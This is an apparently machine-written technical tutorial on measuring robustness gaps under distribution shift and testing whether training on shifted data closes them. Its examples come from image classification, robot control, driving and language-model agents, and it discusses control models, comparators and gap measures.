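# Training on Shifted Conditions: Measuring Robustness Gaps and Testing Whether Training Closes Them

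## Nominal conditions, stress conditions and training on the shift

Machine-learning systems usually perform worse when the conditions of use differ from the conditions of training, a difference called distribution shift. A common remedy is to add changed conditions to the training data, such as grainy photographs for an image classifier, varied friction for a simulated robot, or failing software tools for an agent built on a language model. This tends to help with the changes included in training. It is much harder to show whether it also helps with changes nobody thought to include, which is usually what people deploying a system need to know.

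Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, started with ResNet-50, a standard neural network already trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. It classified 76.1% of clear test photographs correctly, but only 29% of photographs with Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount and makes the picture grainy. The noise doesn't change what a photograph shows, so the correct answers stayed the same. The researchers then trained the network further, adding noise to half the images in every batch. Afterwards it classified 75.9% of clear photographs and 58% of noisy ones correctly.

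The training appears to have succeeded, but the four numbers aren't enough to tell whether the network got better at handling noise or degraded photographs in general, or whether the gain came from the noise or just from the extra training.

### Kinds of distribution shift

The training data come from a distribution p(x, y), where x is an input (such as a photograph) and y is its correct label (such as "dog"). A test distribution q can differ from p in any way, so the notion of distribution shift is too broad to be useful on its own. The thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives an extreme example in which every label in a yes-or-no task is swapped. Only the distribution has changed, yet the new task contradicts the old one. Researchers therefore classify shifts by which parts of the distribution change and which stay the same.

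Noisy photographs are an example of covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input does not. In label shift, some classes become more common and others rarer, but each class looks the same as before. This happens to a program that diagnoses illnesses from symptoms when one illness spreads. In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, so the same input has a different right answer. For example, two professional translators may follow slightly different conventions, and a system trained on one translator's work will score lower when graded against the other's.

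A changed group mix, or sub-population shift, can arise when the data come from several sources. If most of a text collection is American English and most of the users are British, the dialects themselves are unchanged and only their proportions differ. Another kind of shift breaks a spurious correlation, which is a link between the label and some feature that has nothing to do with why the label is correct. The thesis gives an example from the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Crowdworkers asked to write contradicting sentences often just added "not" or "never", and models trained on their sentences failed on test items that contained a negation but no contradiction. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) gives a visual example, in which a classifier may get blond men wrong if most men in the training photographs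 have dark hair.

These kinds overlap. *Change is Hard* (2023) lists spurious correlation and class imbalance among four basic forms of group-mix shift, and real datasets often contain several forms at once. *Rethinking GA²Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser division. In a diversity shift, such as noise on photographs, the test inputs come from a region the training data doesn't cover, but the process that generates the data stays the same. In a correlation shift, a spurious correlation weakens or reverses.

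Systems that act step by step have more places where something can change. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) list five for systems that learn from rewards: the starting situation, what the system observes, how its chosen actions are carried out, how the world responds, and how rewards arise. None of the studies they selected for review tested a change in what the system observes or in how its actions are carried out. They advise stating which changes any claim of robustness covers, because doing well under one establishes nothing about the others.

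### Nominal and stress conditions

Nominal conditions, with distribution P, are the ones a system's builders designed it for and first tested it in. Stress conditions, with distribution Q, differ from these through deliberate or natural changes that leave the task and the correct answer to each item the same. This definition excludes concept shift, in which the correct answers change. Robustness would not help a system that still gives the old answers after such a change, because it needs new labels.

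Roboticists already use "nominal" in this sense. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot control policies, nominal success rates range from 63.8% to 98.5%. Average success rates range from 33.9% to 71.2% under static shifts, which don't involve changes during a run. The ranking of policies can also change under shift. The policy FastWAM succeeds more often than π0.5 under nominal conditions (97.8% versus 93.3%) but less often when conditions change during the run (70.1% versus 73.8%).

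A description of stress conditions must give the shift type, which is a named kind of change (such as blur, a moved camera or a failed tool call), and the severity, which is how strong the change is. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 shift types at five severities each to the ImageNet validation photographs, and the 75 altered versions make up ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method, so different teams can compare results. The 29% in the example is an average over its five severities of Gaussian noise. Their formula for accuracy under corruption also shows how to build a Q from a P. Each photograph x drawn from P is altered by a randomly drawn corruption c and keeps its label y, and accuracy is the probability that the classifier f gives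 f(c(x)) = y.

A held-out test uses material that was not used in training. New photographs are enough to test ordinary accuracy, but testing robustness to a new type of shift requires holding out that type as well, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions. A seen shift is a type that occurs in the training data and is tested on new items. An unseen shift is a type used neither in training nor in choosing among candidate models. For the retrained ResNet-50, Gaussian noise is a seen shift. Fog and defocus blur were absent from its training, but Rusak and colleagues used ImageNet-C results to choose the noise strength, so neither is fully unseen.

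This distinction is easy to lose track of within a single study. The default protocol in *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library for comparing robust reinforcement-learning methods, trains on the nominal task and introduces most shifts only after the policy is frozen. On its tasks in the Isaac Lab robot simulator, however, three of the five methods train across a range of randomised conditions, and the test shifts are no longer held out.

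Training also depends on random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A seed is the number that fixes these choices, so runs that differ only in seed show how much results vary by chance. *RobustRLlib* uses five seeds per method by default and three on the Isaac Lab tasks. Rusak and colleagues plot one retrained network per noise strength, so readers can't tell from the plot how much of a small difference is due to chance.

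### The claim as two inequalities

Let A_P(f) be the average performance of a model f under nominal conditions and A_Q(f) its average performance under stress. Performance can be the share of photographs classified correctly or of tasks completed, as long as higher is better. The robustness gap is

G(f) = A_P(f) − A_Q(f)

For the plain ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise, G is 76.1 − 29, or about 47 points. For the retrained network it is about 18.

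Now let f₁ be a model trained on shifted data and f₀ its control model, which has the same start, budget and method but no shifted data. The claim that training on the shift works comes to two inequalities:

A_Q(f₁) > A_Q(f₀), for an unseen Q

A_P(f₁) ≥ A_P(f₀) − δ

Here δ is the largest nominal loss that the experimenter is willing to accept, and each A should be an average over several seeds.

The plain ResNet-50 is not quite a control in this sense, because it got no extra training, while the noise training ran for another 30 to 90 passes through the data. More training on clear photographs would be very unlikely to double accuracy on noisy ones, but it could account for part of a smaller gain.

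The retrained network lost 0.2 points on clear photographs, which few people would mind. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) reports a less trivial loss in a setting where several agents learn to coordinate. Training that guarded against changes in the environment improved results when the environment changed substantially, but it lowered the average nominal return from 0.366 to between 0.33 and 0.35, a loss of roughly 4% to 10%. Whether that loss is material depends on what the system is for, and δ should be chosen before the results come in, since a δ chosen afterwards can always be made large enough to allow the loss.

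It is tempting to skip all this and report that G got smaller. A smaller G proves neither inequality. Subtract one gap from the other:

G(f₀) − G(f₁) = [A_Q(f₁) − A_Q(f₀)] − [A_P(f₁) − A_P(f₀)]

The gap shrinks if performance under stress rises by more than nominal performance does. It also shrinks if both fall and nominal performance falls further. Rusak and colleagues tested an example of the second case, a ResNet-50 that another team had put through adversarial training, which uses images altered on purpose to fool the network. It scored 60.5% on clear photographs and 20.5% on noisy ones, while the plain network scored 75.2% and 29.3% in the same comparisons. Its gap was therefore smaller, at 40.0 points instead of 45.9, even though it did worse on both kinds of photograph. A classifier that guesses at random has no gap. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) make the same objection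 in *ControlledShifts* about programs that predict the movements of road users, where a weak predictor may degrade little because it performed poorly to begin with.

The gap can also mislead in the other direction. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) imagine one model with accuracies of 80% and 75% on standard and shifted tests, and another with 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both tests, but its gap is 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. They would still call the first more robust, because standard accuracy confounds the comparison, and they propose measures that correct for it. Readers need all four accuracies to check whichever measure is used.

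### Why it could work, and why it could fail

Training on shifts could work through coverage, meaning that the training data include conditions like those of the test, so the test is no longer much of a shift. It could also work by removing reliance on fragile features. For example, a network may recognise dogs partly by the fine texture of their fur. Noise hides that texture, so a network trained on noisy images has to use a more robust feature, such as the outline, which may survive blur too. If coverage is the reason training works, gains should appear on the trained shifts and close relatives of them, whereas removing reliance on fragile features should also help with shifts that look quite different but damage the same features. Training could fail because the network learns each shift separately. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found this in *Generalisation in humans and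 deep neural networks*. They trained networks of the ResNet-50 type on eight image conditions at once and left out one kind of noise, either uniform noise (a random change to every pixel, within fixed bounds) or salt-and-pepper noise (random pixels turned black or white). The networks did well on all eight conditions but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise left out, compared with about 6% for guessing and above 70% for a network trained on that noise.

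The retrained ResNet-50 gives a more mixed picture. These are the accuracies that Rusak and colleagues report, in per cent, with the altered photographs averaged over five severities:

| Test photographs | Plain network | After noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 76.1 | 75.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 57 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 47 |
| Altered contrast | 39 | 39 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 |

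Impulse noise is the colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, and the network gained 33 points of accuracy on it without having trained on it. Coverage can explain this gain if a closely related type of noise counts as covered. The 8-point gain on blur is harder to explain this way, because a blurred photograph looks nothing like a grainy one, though both lose fine detail. Accuracy on fog fell slightly. Average accuracy over the 12 shift types in ImageNet-C that are not noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, so some of the benefit carried over, but far less than the noise result alone would suggest.

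It is not fully clear why training on one kind of noise helped with another here but not for Geirhos and colleagues. Rusak and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments used much stronger noise. Rusak and colleagues also started from a network that already worked, whereas Geirhos and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. Noise severity and starting point can determine whether the same idea appears to work.

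### The steps of a sound test

1. Choose the stress conditions, and check that a lower score comes from the shift and not from items that are simply harder.
2. Choose the measure of the gap, and fix δ.
3. Build the training distribution, and train a control model with the same start and budget.
4. Keep the test conditions out of the training data and out of every choice between models.
5. Train with enough seeds, and test on enough items, to tell an effect from luck.
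6. Repeat the test on other benchmarks. A network that copes with the computer-made corruptions of ImageNet-C may still fail on photographs that somebody else took.

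## Choosing stress conditions and separating shift from difficulty

The changes most worth testing are those that have already caused failures. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* grew out of a few simple trials with robot policies that had nearly mastered an older set of tabletop tasks. When the researchers moved the target object, the policies reached for its usual position in training. When they removed the object, the policies still made the grasping movement. Replacing the instruction with meaningless tokens hardly changed the policies' movements.

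Moving the object makes a good stress condition because the instruction still has a correct outcome. Removing the object or scrambling the instruction exposes a flaw in the policy but leaves no correct action, so a success rate would be meaningless. The finished benchmark includes moved objects and reworded instructions, but not missing objects or scrambled instructions.

If nobody has recorded failures, designers can trace how data reaches the system and ask what might change along the way. Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) did this for programs that detect disease in chest X-rays and skin photographs in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*. They varied contrast, brightness, gamma (which lightens or darkens the mid-tones), sharpness and blur because all five relate directly to how a clinic takes the image.

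### Valid items, severities and pairs

A shift must not make the original label wrong or the task impossible. Strong blur can erase a small skin lesion, making "healthy" a reasonable answer for an image still labeled "diseased". For robot tasks, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* requires that an added obstacle leave a collision-free route and that a container with a changed opening still have room for the object. Reviewers ran each of the 1,648 combinations of task and shift twice in each of six rounds, watched more than 82 hours of video, and repaired or removed whatever was broken. Few teams will do that much, but they can at least inspect a sample of each shift type at its highest severity, where items are most likely to break.

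Each stress condition needs to be tested at several severity levels, because a single level may be so mild that every model passes or so strong that every model fails. Islam and colleagues used six levels for each of their five changes. Performance moved steadily in one direction as severity rose, so they could report one level in each direction without hiding a reversal. A standard summary score, which measures how well a model ranks diseased cases above healthy ones, mostly held steady under stress. However, the rates of correct detections and false alarms changed at a fixed decision threshold, which would affect a clinic that kept its old threshold.

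Wherever possible, each stressed item should have a nominal twin, such as the same photograph without the blur or the same task without the obstacle. Suppose a classifier gets 85 of 100 photographs right when they are clear and 75 right when they are blurred. The 10-point gap can't come from a harder choice of photographs, because the photographs are the same. But the blur may have made them harder for any viewer, and pairing can't rule that out.

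### Counting the changed factors

Real conditions rarely change one at a time. A car that leaves a country road for a city may also arrive after dark. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, split driving conditions into five factors: scene, season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. They assign each test condition a number k, the count of factors on which it differs from the training condition, or from the nearest one if there are several. For a program trained among cars on rural roads on dry summer days, the same roads at night have k = 1 and a city at night has k = 2.

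The researchers ran 100 short drives per condition in VISTA, a simulator built from recordings of real drives. A small network that learned to steer directly from camera images completed 100% of drives at k = 0, 63.3% at k = 1, 56.3% at k = 2 and 49.4% at k = 3. Across models, moving from country to city and from day to night each cut success by about 31% on average. Swapping cars for animals cut it by about 10%, and light rain by about 7%.

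An average for each k can still mislead, because different conditions go into it. The best program in the study used image features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained model that links pictures and text. It averaged 89.0%, 87.6% and 89.8% at k = 1, 2 and 3, as if the third change had helped. But the average at k = 1 includes the program's worst condition, city driving by day, while the average at k = 3 covers only three conditions, and none of them is a dry city day. It is more informative to follow one sequence of changes:

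| Test condition (summer, dry) | k | Drives completed |
|---|---|---|
| Country, day, cars | 0 | 100% |
| Country, night, cars | 1 | 92.1% |
| City, day, cars | 1 | 60.6% |
| City, night, cars | 2 | 84.8% |
| City, night, animals | 3 | 86.0% |

If the losses from city and night simply added up, the program would complete 52.7% of city drives at night. It completed 84.8%, more than in the city by day. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make edges easier to see. Other pairs had the opposite result. Changing both from spring to summer and from day to night cut success by 81%. Tests of single changes therefore can't replace tests of combinations, and the combinations to test first are those that will occur in use.

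The number k also depends on the training data. When the researchers added country driving at night to the training data, city driving at night moved from k = 2 to k = 1, although the test had not changed. Models with different training data should be compared on named conditions, such as city driving at night (84.8% before the addition and 89.2% after), because their scores at k = 1 come from different tests.

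### Shifts before a run and faults during it

For a system that acts step by step, the timing of a change matters too. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* has 22 static shifts, which stay fixed for a whole run, and 20 runtime interventions, which are triggered by an event during the run. A robot can handle a static shift by making a good plan at the start, but a runtime intervention may force it to drop a plan it is already carrying out. Similarly, an agent built on a language model may face a tool that is missing from the start or one that fails halfway through the job.

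Some static shifts have a runtime counterpart, and neither version is consistently harder. The policy LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of runs when the container was in a new place from the start, but in only 29.2% when the container moved after the robot had picked up the object. For camera changes, it succeeded in only 6.3% of runs when the camera was out of place throughout, but in 60.8% when the camera moved during the run, probably because the robot then had its familiar view for part of the task.

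The results for combined shifts need more caution. One combination pairs a change in the fit between object and container with a change of colour. Each change alone left the five policies in this experiment with success rates between 70% and 99%, but both together left them with rates between 9% and 13%. If the two changes caused failures independently, the policy π0.5 would succeed in about 65% of runs (0.70 × 0.925), but it succeeded in 12.5%. The researchers conclude that robustness to single shifts can collapse when shifts combine.

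The combined shifts may instead have made seven of the eight evaluation tasks impossible. That would explain why five quite different policies all scored close to 12.5%, which is exactly one in eight. A new colour doesn't make an opening tighter, so a fault in the combined scenes is a real possibility. The 1,648 reviewed items were single shifts, so the review did not cover these scenes. Success rates for each task, or a person steering the robot by hand, could show whether the tasks were still possible.

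A low score is easier to interpret when at least one system does well. Under fixed delays and altered control rates, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded in 5% of runs or fewer. The other two, X-VLA and LingBot-VA, succeeded in 71.7% and 86.7%, so the tasks were still possible.

### When the stress set is simply harder

The same doubt arises wherever the stress items are not altered copies of nominal ones, because the rule for choosing them may favour hard items. Madras and Zemel, in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, write such rules as a function φ(C) of the information C recorded for each item, with φ(C) equal to 1 for items that go into the stress set. In a wildlife task from WILDS, a collection of naturally shifted datasets by Koh and colleagues (2021), φ selects photographs from cameras outside a list of 245. In ImageNet-A, φ selects photographs for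 which an existing model gave the correct label a probability of 15% or less.

A camera's ID number isn't inherently linked to difficulty, although some cameras may be in darker places. ImageNet-A, however, is hard by design, so a low score on it partly reflects how its makers chose the photographs. It is still useful for comparing two models, but the drop in score from ordinary ImageNet doesn't measure the effect of a shift.

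Two rules meant to capture the same idea can also select different items. Madras and Zemel looked for objects in unusual surroundings within one photograph collection. One of their rules selects aeroplane pictures that lack the objects usually seen with aeroplanes, such as sky. The other selects aeroplane pictures whose captions differ from typical aeroplane captions. The first rule selected a view from inside a cabin. A model might fail on that picture because the setting is unusual or because so little of the aeroplane is visible. Models did worse on the selected pictures than on the rest for nearly all of the 171 kinds of object and background they tested, which fits both explanations.

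### The second ImageNet test set

The best-studied case of confusing shift with difficulty involves a test set meant to avoid shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period. They then showed paid online workers grids of 48 photographs and asked which ones contained a given object. The share of workers who select a photograph is its selection frequency, and a low value usually means an unclear picture or a doubtful label.

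"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" built three test sets of 10,000 photographs each from one pool of candidates. The sets differ in selection frequency, the fraction of crowd workers who judged that a photograph showed its labelled class. The main set matches the selection frequencies of the original ImageNet photographs class by class. The second uses photographs with a frequency of at least 0.7, and the third uses those with the highest frequencies. The researchers also checked the labels by hand.

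| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 0.71 | – |
| Matched frequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

On the matched set, the models lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy, with the best one falling from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance can't explain this, since the margin of error with 10,000 photographs is at most about one point. Better models lost slightly less, and the ranking barely changed. This is evidence against the explanation that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test photographs, because the newest models, which had undergone the most tuning, should then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder. Difficulty can matter a lot, since the choice of photographs alone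 moved average accuracy by 14 points across the three test sets.

They also show with a small mathematical model that a change in difficulty would produce this pattern. Give each classifier a skill s and each photograph a difficulty τ, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

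A = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

A harder test set has a larger μ, which lowers the value inside Φ by the same amount for every classifier. A reduction of 0.35 lowers an accuracy of 80% to about 69% and one of 60% to about 46%. The straight line the researchers fitted to the real results gives 68.6% and 46.4%. They warn that the model is only an illustration, but it shows why one would expect a test that is merely harder to cause a large drop in accuracy without changing the ranking.

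The result was still puzzling because the researchers had matched selection frequency to keep the new set from being harder, and the new set's frequency was even slightly higher, at 0.73 against 0.71. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced the problem to the matching. About ten workers had judged each photograph, so each measured frequency was only a rough estimate of the true one.

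They explain the consequence with two piles of coins, one rigged to always land heads and one fair. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads each time, their records will match those of the rigged coins, but further flips would reveal that they are fair. Similarly, the Flickr pool contained many mediocre photographs, and some of them got a high selection frequency by luck. The original ImageNet photographs had already passed a quality filter, so a high frequency was more often accurate.

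In a simplified version of the process, the new test set is a mixture of images that resemble ImageNet and images that resemble the unfiltered pool. With n workers per photograph, the fraction resembling ImageNet is n / (n + α + β), where α and β describe how quality varies in the pool. If α = β = 2, this fraction is 71% with ten workers and 91% with forty, and it stays below 100% for any finite number of workers.

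Engstrom and colleagues then asked 40 new workers about each photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, so a lead of 2 points had become a deficit of almost 5. To see what this did to accuracy, they split the drop into two main parts:

old accuracy − new accuracy = (old accuracy − adjusted accuracy) + (adjusted accuracy − new accuracy)

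The adjusted accuracy is what a model would score on the new photographs if their true selection frequencies were distributed like those of the old ones. The second bracket is therefore the part of the drop that comes from selection. The researchers' best estimate is that selection accounts for 8.1 points of the full 11.7 ± 1.0 point drop, leaving 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

That estimate relies on a statistical model of the workers' errors, and simpler methods leave more of the drop unexplained. Reweighting the photographs by their newly measured frequencies leaves 5.7 points, and a standard correction for small samples reduces this to 4.6. The 5.7 is probably too high, because even 40 workers give a noisy measurement, but even that figure would mean selection explains half of the original drop. The rest could come from a real difference between the photographs or some fitting to the old test set.

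### Comparing with a model trained on the target

Selection frequency happened to be available for ImageNet. A more general method, which Koh and colleagues use in WILDS, is to train a comparison model on the target conditions, meaning the conditions of the stress test. Call this model t. The robustness gap of the control model f₀ then splits in two:

G(f₀) = [A_Q(t) − A_Q(f₀)] + [A_P(f₀) − A_Q(t)]

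The first bracket is the accuracy that f₀ loses because it did not train on the stress conditions. The second is the accuracy still lost by t, which did train on them, and is an estimate of how much harder the stress items are. If f₀ scores 85% under nominal conditions and 60% under stress, and t scores 78% under stress, then 18 of the 25 points lost come from the shift and 7 from difficulty.

The driving study includes a similar comparison. The program trained only on country roads by day completed 63.6% of daytime city drives among animals. A version also trained on country roads at night and city roads by day, both among cars, completed 87.5%. By this measure, training recovered about two thirds of the 36-point loss, so most of the loss in cities came from unfamiliarity. Some of the improvement may have come from the added night driving or from more training data.

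The comparison model must be good enough to show what is possible. If it has only a few target examples, it will score poorly, and the stress conditions will look harder than they are. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* fine-tuned π0.5 on 800 demonstrations of shifted tasks and 800 ordinary ones. The ordinary demonstrations covered all 40 tasks in the benchmark, but the shifted ones left out the eight tasks used for testing. With obstacles in the robot's path, success on those eight tasks rose from 19.8% to 96.3%, so the obstacles had not made the tasks inherently hard.

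With camera changes, success rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%. Another policy, Cosmos Policy, reached 57.1% under the same changes without this training, so a displaced camera does not make the tasks nearly impossible. A high score for the target-trained model shows that the items are feasible, but a low score does not show that they are infeasible, because the training may have been inadequate. The experiment also lacks a copy of π0.5 trained for equally long on ordinary demonstrations alone, so extra training may explain part of the smaller gains.

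When target data are scarce, the comparison model can train on a mix of nominal and target examples, with as many examples in total as the control.

### Human accuracy on the same items

When no target training data exist, human accuracy can serve as a comparison. If it falls as far as the model's, the change has probably removed information or spoiled labels. If people do as well as before, the information is still there and the model is failing to use it. Recht and colleagues made this comparison on a new test set they had collected for CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small pictures. Models lost between 3 and 15 points on the new set, but average human accuracy did not change significantly, so difficulty for people doesn't explain the models' drop.

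If human accuracy is used to measure difficulty, the people must do the same task as the model. ImageNet's selection frequencies don't qualify, because it is much easier to confirm that a picture shows a throne than to choose "throne" from 1,000 classes. A model may also exceed human accuracy, for example by detecting patterns in an X-ray that a radiologist misses.

### Splitting a drop by kind of input

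Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) offer a way to split a performance drop that needs labelled test items from both conditions but no model trained on the target. Let a_P(x) be the model's accuracy on inputs of kind x under nominal conditions, and a_Q(x) its accuracy on the same kind under stress. Let S be a shared distribution that covers only inputs found in both conditions, with weights proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). Writing E for an average over a distribution, the gap is

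G = [E_P(a_P) − E_S(a_P)] + [E_S(a_P) − E_S(a_Q)] + [E_S(a_Q) − E_Q(a_Q)]

An invented wildlife camera example shows what each bracket measures. The nominal photographs were taken during the day and at dusk, and half of the stress photographs were taken at night.

| Kind | Share in P | Share in Q | Share in S | Accuracy under P | Accuracy under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 75% | 25% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
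| Dusk | 25% | 25% | 40% | 70% | 60% |
| Night | 0% | 50% | 0% | – | 50% |

Overall accuracy is 85% under P and 62.5% under Q, a gap of 22.5 points. Over the shared distribution S, accuracy is 82% with the nominal figures and 78% with the stress figures. The first bracket is 3 points, lost because dusk photographs, which are familiar but harder, have become more common relative to day photographs. The second is 4 points, lost on photographs of the same kind. This should be close to zero in a sound stress set. If it isn't, either the correct answers have changed or the description of the inputs omits something, such as a different lens. The third bracket, 15.5 points, comes from night photographs, which the nominal data don't contain.

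This locates the loss at night but doesn't show whether night photographs are unfamiliar or just hard. Testing a target-trained model could show which. If it scored 75% at night, training could recover 12.5 of the 15.5 points, because night photographs make up half of the stress set.

For photographs, nobody knows the shares in advance, so analysts estimate them by training a classifier to tell nominal items from stress items. If the classifier never makes a mistake, the two conditions have no inputs in common and S doesn't exist. This will often happen with computer-made noise or blur, but in those cases every stressed item can be paired with a nominal version of itself.

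### Which comparator to use

If training data from the stress conditions exist, the best comparator is a target-trained model, meaning one trained on those data from the same starting point and with the same budget as the control. It should be used only to interpret the gap, so that the shift stays unseen for the model under test. Checking human accuracy on a sample is still worthwhile, because a target-trained model can learn to reproduce faulty labels.

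If no such data exist, the experimenter can still safely claim that one model does better than another under stress, because both face the same items and added difficulty affects them equally. The experimenter can also report how far accuracy fell, but can't attribute the whole fall to the shift. If the items are paired and human accuracy is unchanged, the experimenter can also say that the model fails to use information that is still present.

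Without a comparator, it is also hard to judge how much of the shift's effect a remedy removes. Suppose the control model's gap is 20 points, of which 8 come from difficulty that no training could remove. A method that eliminates the entire effect of the shift would close only 12 points and would look 60% effective.

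## Choosing a measure of the gap

Even with sound stress items, the size of a robustness gap depends on how the drop in performance is expressed, and the ranking of the models can too. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the conclusions can differ. It presents NoisyAgent, a method that trains language-model agents in simulated service jobs where some users are vague and some tools malfunction. One of the models was Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, tested on retail tasks with and without noise. The version trained with NoisyAgent was compared with the untrained base model and with a version trained by ordinary reinforcement learning using GSPO.

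| Version of Qwen3-8B | Clean success | Noisy success | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Log-odds drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.31% | 24.12% | 11.19 points | 31.7% | 0.54 |
| Ordinary training (GSPO) | 46.49% | 31.80% | 14.69 points | 31.6% | 0.62 |
| Noise training | 47.59% | 36.40% | 11.19 points | 23.5% | 0.46 |

The absolute drop is the robustness gap G as defined earlier. The other two columns come from the same pair of scores:

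relative drop = (A_P − A_Q) / A_P

log-odds drop = logit(A_P) − logit(A_Q), where logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a))

The three measures give different results, although all are calculated correctly from the same six numbers. By the absolute drop, noise training did not improve the base model's robustness, and ordinary training made it worse. By the relative drop, ordinary training appears harmless, and noise training appears to have removed about a quarter of the drop. In log-odds, noise training improved robustness and ordinary training reduced it.

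### What each kind of drop counts

The absolute drop measures how many more failures the shifted conditions cause. Over 1,000 retail jobs, noise would cause about 112 more failures for the noise-trained agent, which is the figure an operator needs when each failure costs money. But this measure makes weak models look more robust than they are, as noted earlier, and it can also make a model look less robust because it does well under nominal conditions. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that supplied the noisy retail tasks, tested a wide range of agents with faulty tools. Qwen3-Max in its reasoning mode fell from 87% to 56%, and OpenAI's o3 fell from 70% to 57%. The drops are 31 and 13 points, yet the two agents do about equally well with faulty tools, and Qwen3-Max does much better without them.

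The relative drop makes sense if noise causes an agent to fail a fixed share of the tasks it would otherwise have finished. One weakness is that which of two falls looks worse can depend on whether you count successes or failures. A fall from 90% to 80% loses a ninth of the successes but doubles the failures, while a fall from 60% to 50% loses a sixth of the successes and increases the failures by only a quarter. The relative drop also ignores guessing. On a yes-or-no task, a model that goes from 95% to 50% has a relative drop of only 47%, even though it now does no better than a coin flip.

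Log-odds treat successes and failures alike, so swapping them changes only the sign. A fall from 90% to 80% is 0.81 in log-odds, and a fall from 60% to 50% is 0.41. But the scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. A fall from 99.9% to 99% is 2.31, slightly more than a fall from 90% to 50%, and a score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds. Few people have an intuition for the unit, so a log-odds drop should always be reported with the raw scores.

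### Gap closure and the right baseline

Much of the disagreement about Qwen3-8B comes from comparing the noise-trained agent with the base model, which is the wrong baseline because it had no reinforcement learning. The GSPO version is a much better control because Chen and colleagues built their method on GSPO. When they removed the noise from their method and tested it on food-delivery tasks, its scores were identical to those they list for GSPO.

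Gap closure is the share of the control's gap that training removes:

gap closure = (G(f₀) − G(f₁)) / G(f₀)

Compared with GSPO, the trained model's absolute drop is (14.69 − 11.19) / 14.69, or 24%, smaller. The same calculation gives 26% for both relative drops and log-odds. Compared with the base model, the reductions are 0% for absolute drops, 26% for relative drops and 15% for log-odds. The choice of measure therefore hardly matters here with the right control, GSPO. The measures won't always agree this closely, but they do when the control and the trained model have similar nominal scores, as they do here (46.49% and 47.59%).

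Gap closure is a ratio, so it becomes erratic when the control's gap is small. Across the six groups of tasks that Chen and colleagues tested, closure for Qwen3-8B ranges from 3% on in-store services to 86% on both food delivery and travel bookings. On the travel tasks, even the best version succeeded only 5% of the time and the control's gap was 1.75 points, so a few lucky runs could have produced the 86%. Adding up the gaps over all six groups before dividing gives 38%, a steadier figure than any of the six.

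Closure also has the main fault of the gap. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 described earlier gets a closure of 13%, even though it did worse than the plain network on both kinds of photograph.

Another reason for caution about the retail result is that the training and the test use overlapping types of noise. Eight of the twelve people who wrote the NoisyAgent paper also wrote the noise benchmark paper, which is common when a team builds a test and then a remedy. The training included ambiguous, inconsistent and redundant user requests, and tool results that failed, were cut short, misled the agent or contained useless extra material. The benchmark includes all seven types and adds users who drift off topic and users who probe the limits of what the agent knows. Wang and colleagues produced their noise differently, by tuning the instructions of a noise-writing model until it disrupted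 a strong reference agent. The wording of the noise was therefore new to the trained agent, but most of the types were not, so the 24% closure is mainly evidence about types of shift seen in training.

### Errors relative to a reference model

With many shift types, somebody has to decide how to average them. A plain average lets the hardest types dominate, because errors on them are largest. Hendrycks and Dietterich deal with this in ImageNet-C by dividing each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Let E_s,c(f) be the error rate of model f on corruption type c at severity s. The corruption error is

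CE_c(f) = Σ_s E_s,c(f) / Σ_s E_s,c(AlexNet)

with both sums over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, averages this over the 15 types, and by convention people multiply it by 100, so that AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

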